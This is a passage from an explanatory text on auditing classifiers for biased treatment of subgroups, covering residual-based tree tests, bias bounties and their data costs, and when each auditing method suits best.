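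*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) combines a residual audit with a search for unreliable predictions. One version of the method sorts the examples by a feature, such as age, and keeps a running total of each residual minus the average residual. If the total moves further from zero than chance would explain, the tree splits the data at that point. A second test does the same with the squared residuals, after removing any difference in bias. It could reveal, for example, that an essay-grading program scores non-native speakers erratically, even though their scores are not too low on average.

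The second test is less useful for yes-or-no outcomes, because noise alone makes the residuals vary more at a score of 0.5 than at 0.9. The first test can't detect a bias that is the same for everyone, because it subtracts the overall average.

### Bias bounties

In a bias bounty, participants look for groups that a classifier serves badly. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, also require them to submit a better model for the group. This excludes groups that are simply hard to predict, such as photographs of partly hidden faces. The organizer checks each submission on held-out data by multiplying the group's share of the data by the reduction in its average loss. If the product is large enough, the organizer uses the new model for that group. If an update makes predictions noticeably worse for a previously submitted group, the organizer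 restores an earlier model for that group.

Participants can use any method, so they can find errors that a simple auditor misses. In the earlier example, a lender refuses a whole group by giving every member the group's average score. A participant whose model separates the members likely to repay from the rest would cut the group's error rate from 42% to 10%. Since the group makes up a fifth of applicants, the overall error rate would fall by 6.4 percentage points.

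A residual audit is better than a bounty at finding small biases. With squared error as the loss, subtracting a group's bias b from its scores reduces the group's average loss by b², so correcting any confirmed bias produces a better model to submit to a bounty. But if the group is 2% of the population and its bias is 0.1, the overall loss falls by only 0.0002, which is too little for most bounties to reward. If the loss counts only wrong decisions, correcting a bias that never moves a score across 1/2 earns no reward.

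Checking submissions can also take a lot of data. Globus-Harris and colleagues' theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out examples to detect overall improvements of 0.05 across a thousand submissions with a 5% chance of failure, and only 9.1 million for a million submissions. These are worst-case figures, and their experiments used far simpler checks of whether a model improved on held-out data.

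Those experiments also show that the best model for a group isn't always one trained on that group. One experiment, on an employment task, used separate decision trees trained for several racial groups. For three of those groups, the combined classifier after the sixth update was more accurate than the group's own tree.

### When is each method the better choice?

If a law or policy already names the groups and the auditor can find out who belongs to them, a fixed-group table is the best place to start, because it needs the fewest labels and doesn't depend on a search succeeding. The false-positive-rate auditor is the right choice when unequal mistakes matter even if the scores are accurate, for example when a false positive keeps someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

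For tables with a modest number of categorical features, Zhang and Neill's results favor the subset scan if the bias may extend over several related values, and a linear audit with combined features if the bias is limited to one combination of values. The scan is also preferable when someone has to read and check the group's definition, though a shallow tree can also produce a readable definition. A residual audit can use numerical features or many weak indicators of membership without dividing each feature into categories.

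For images and text, results from the 2022 benchmark favor clustering for retrieving examples of a rare or mislabelled subclass. A residual audit is better when outcomes are noisy, or when the auditor wants to correct the scores of new inputs whose labels are unknown. A bias bounty suits an owner who has plenty of held-out labels and can keep updating the classifier. An outside auditor with a few thousand labels and no list of groups is usually better off with a residual audit or a scan.
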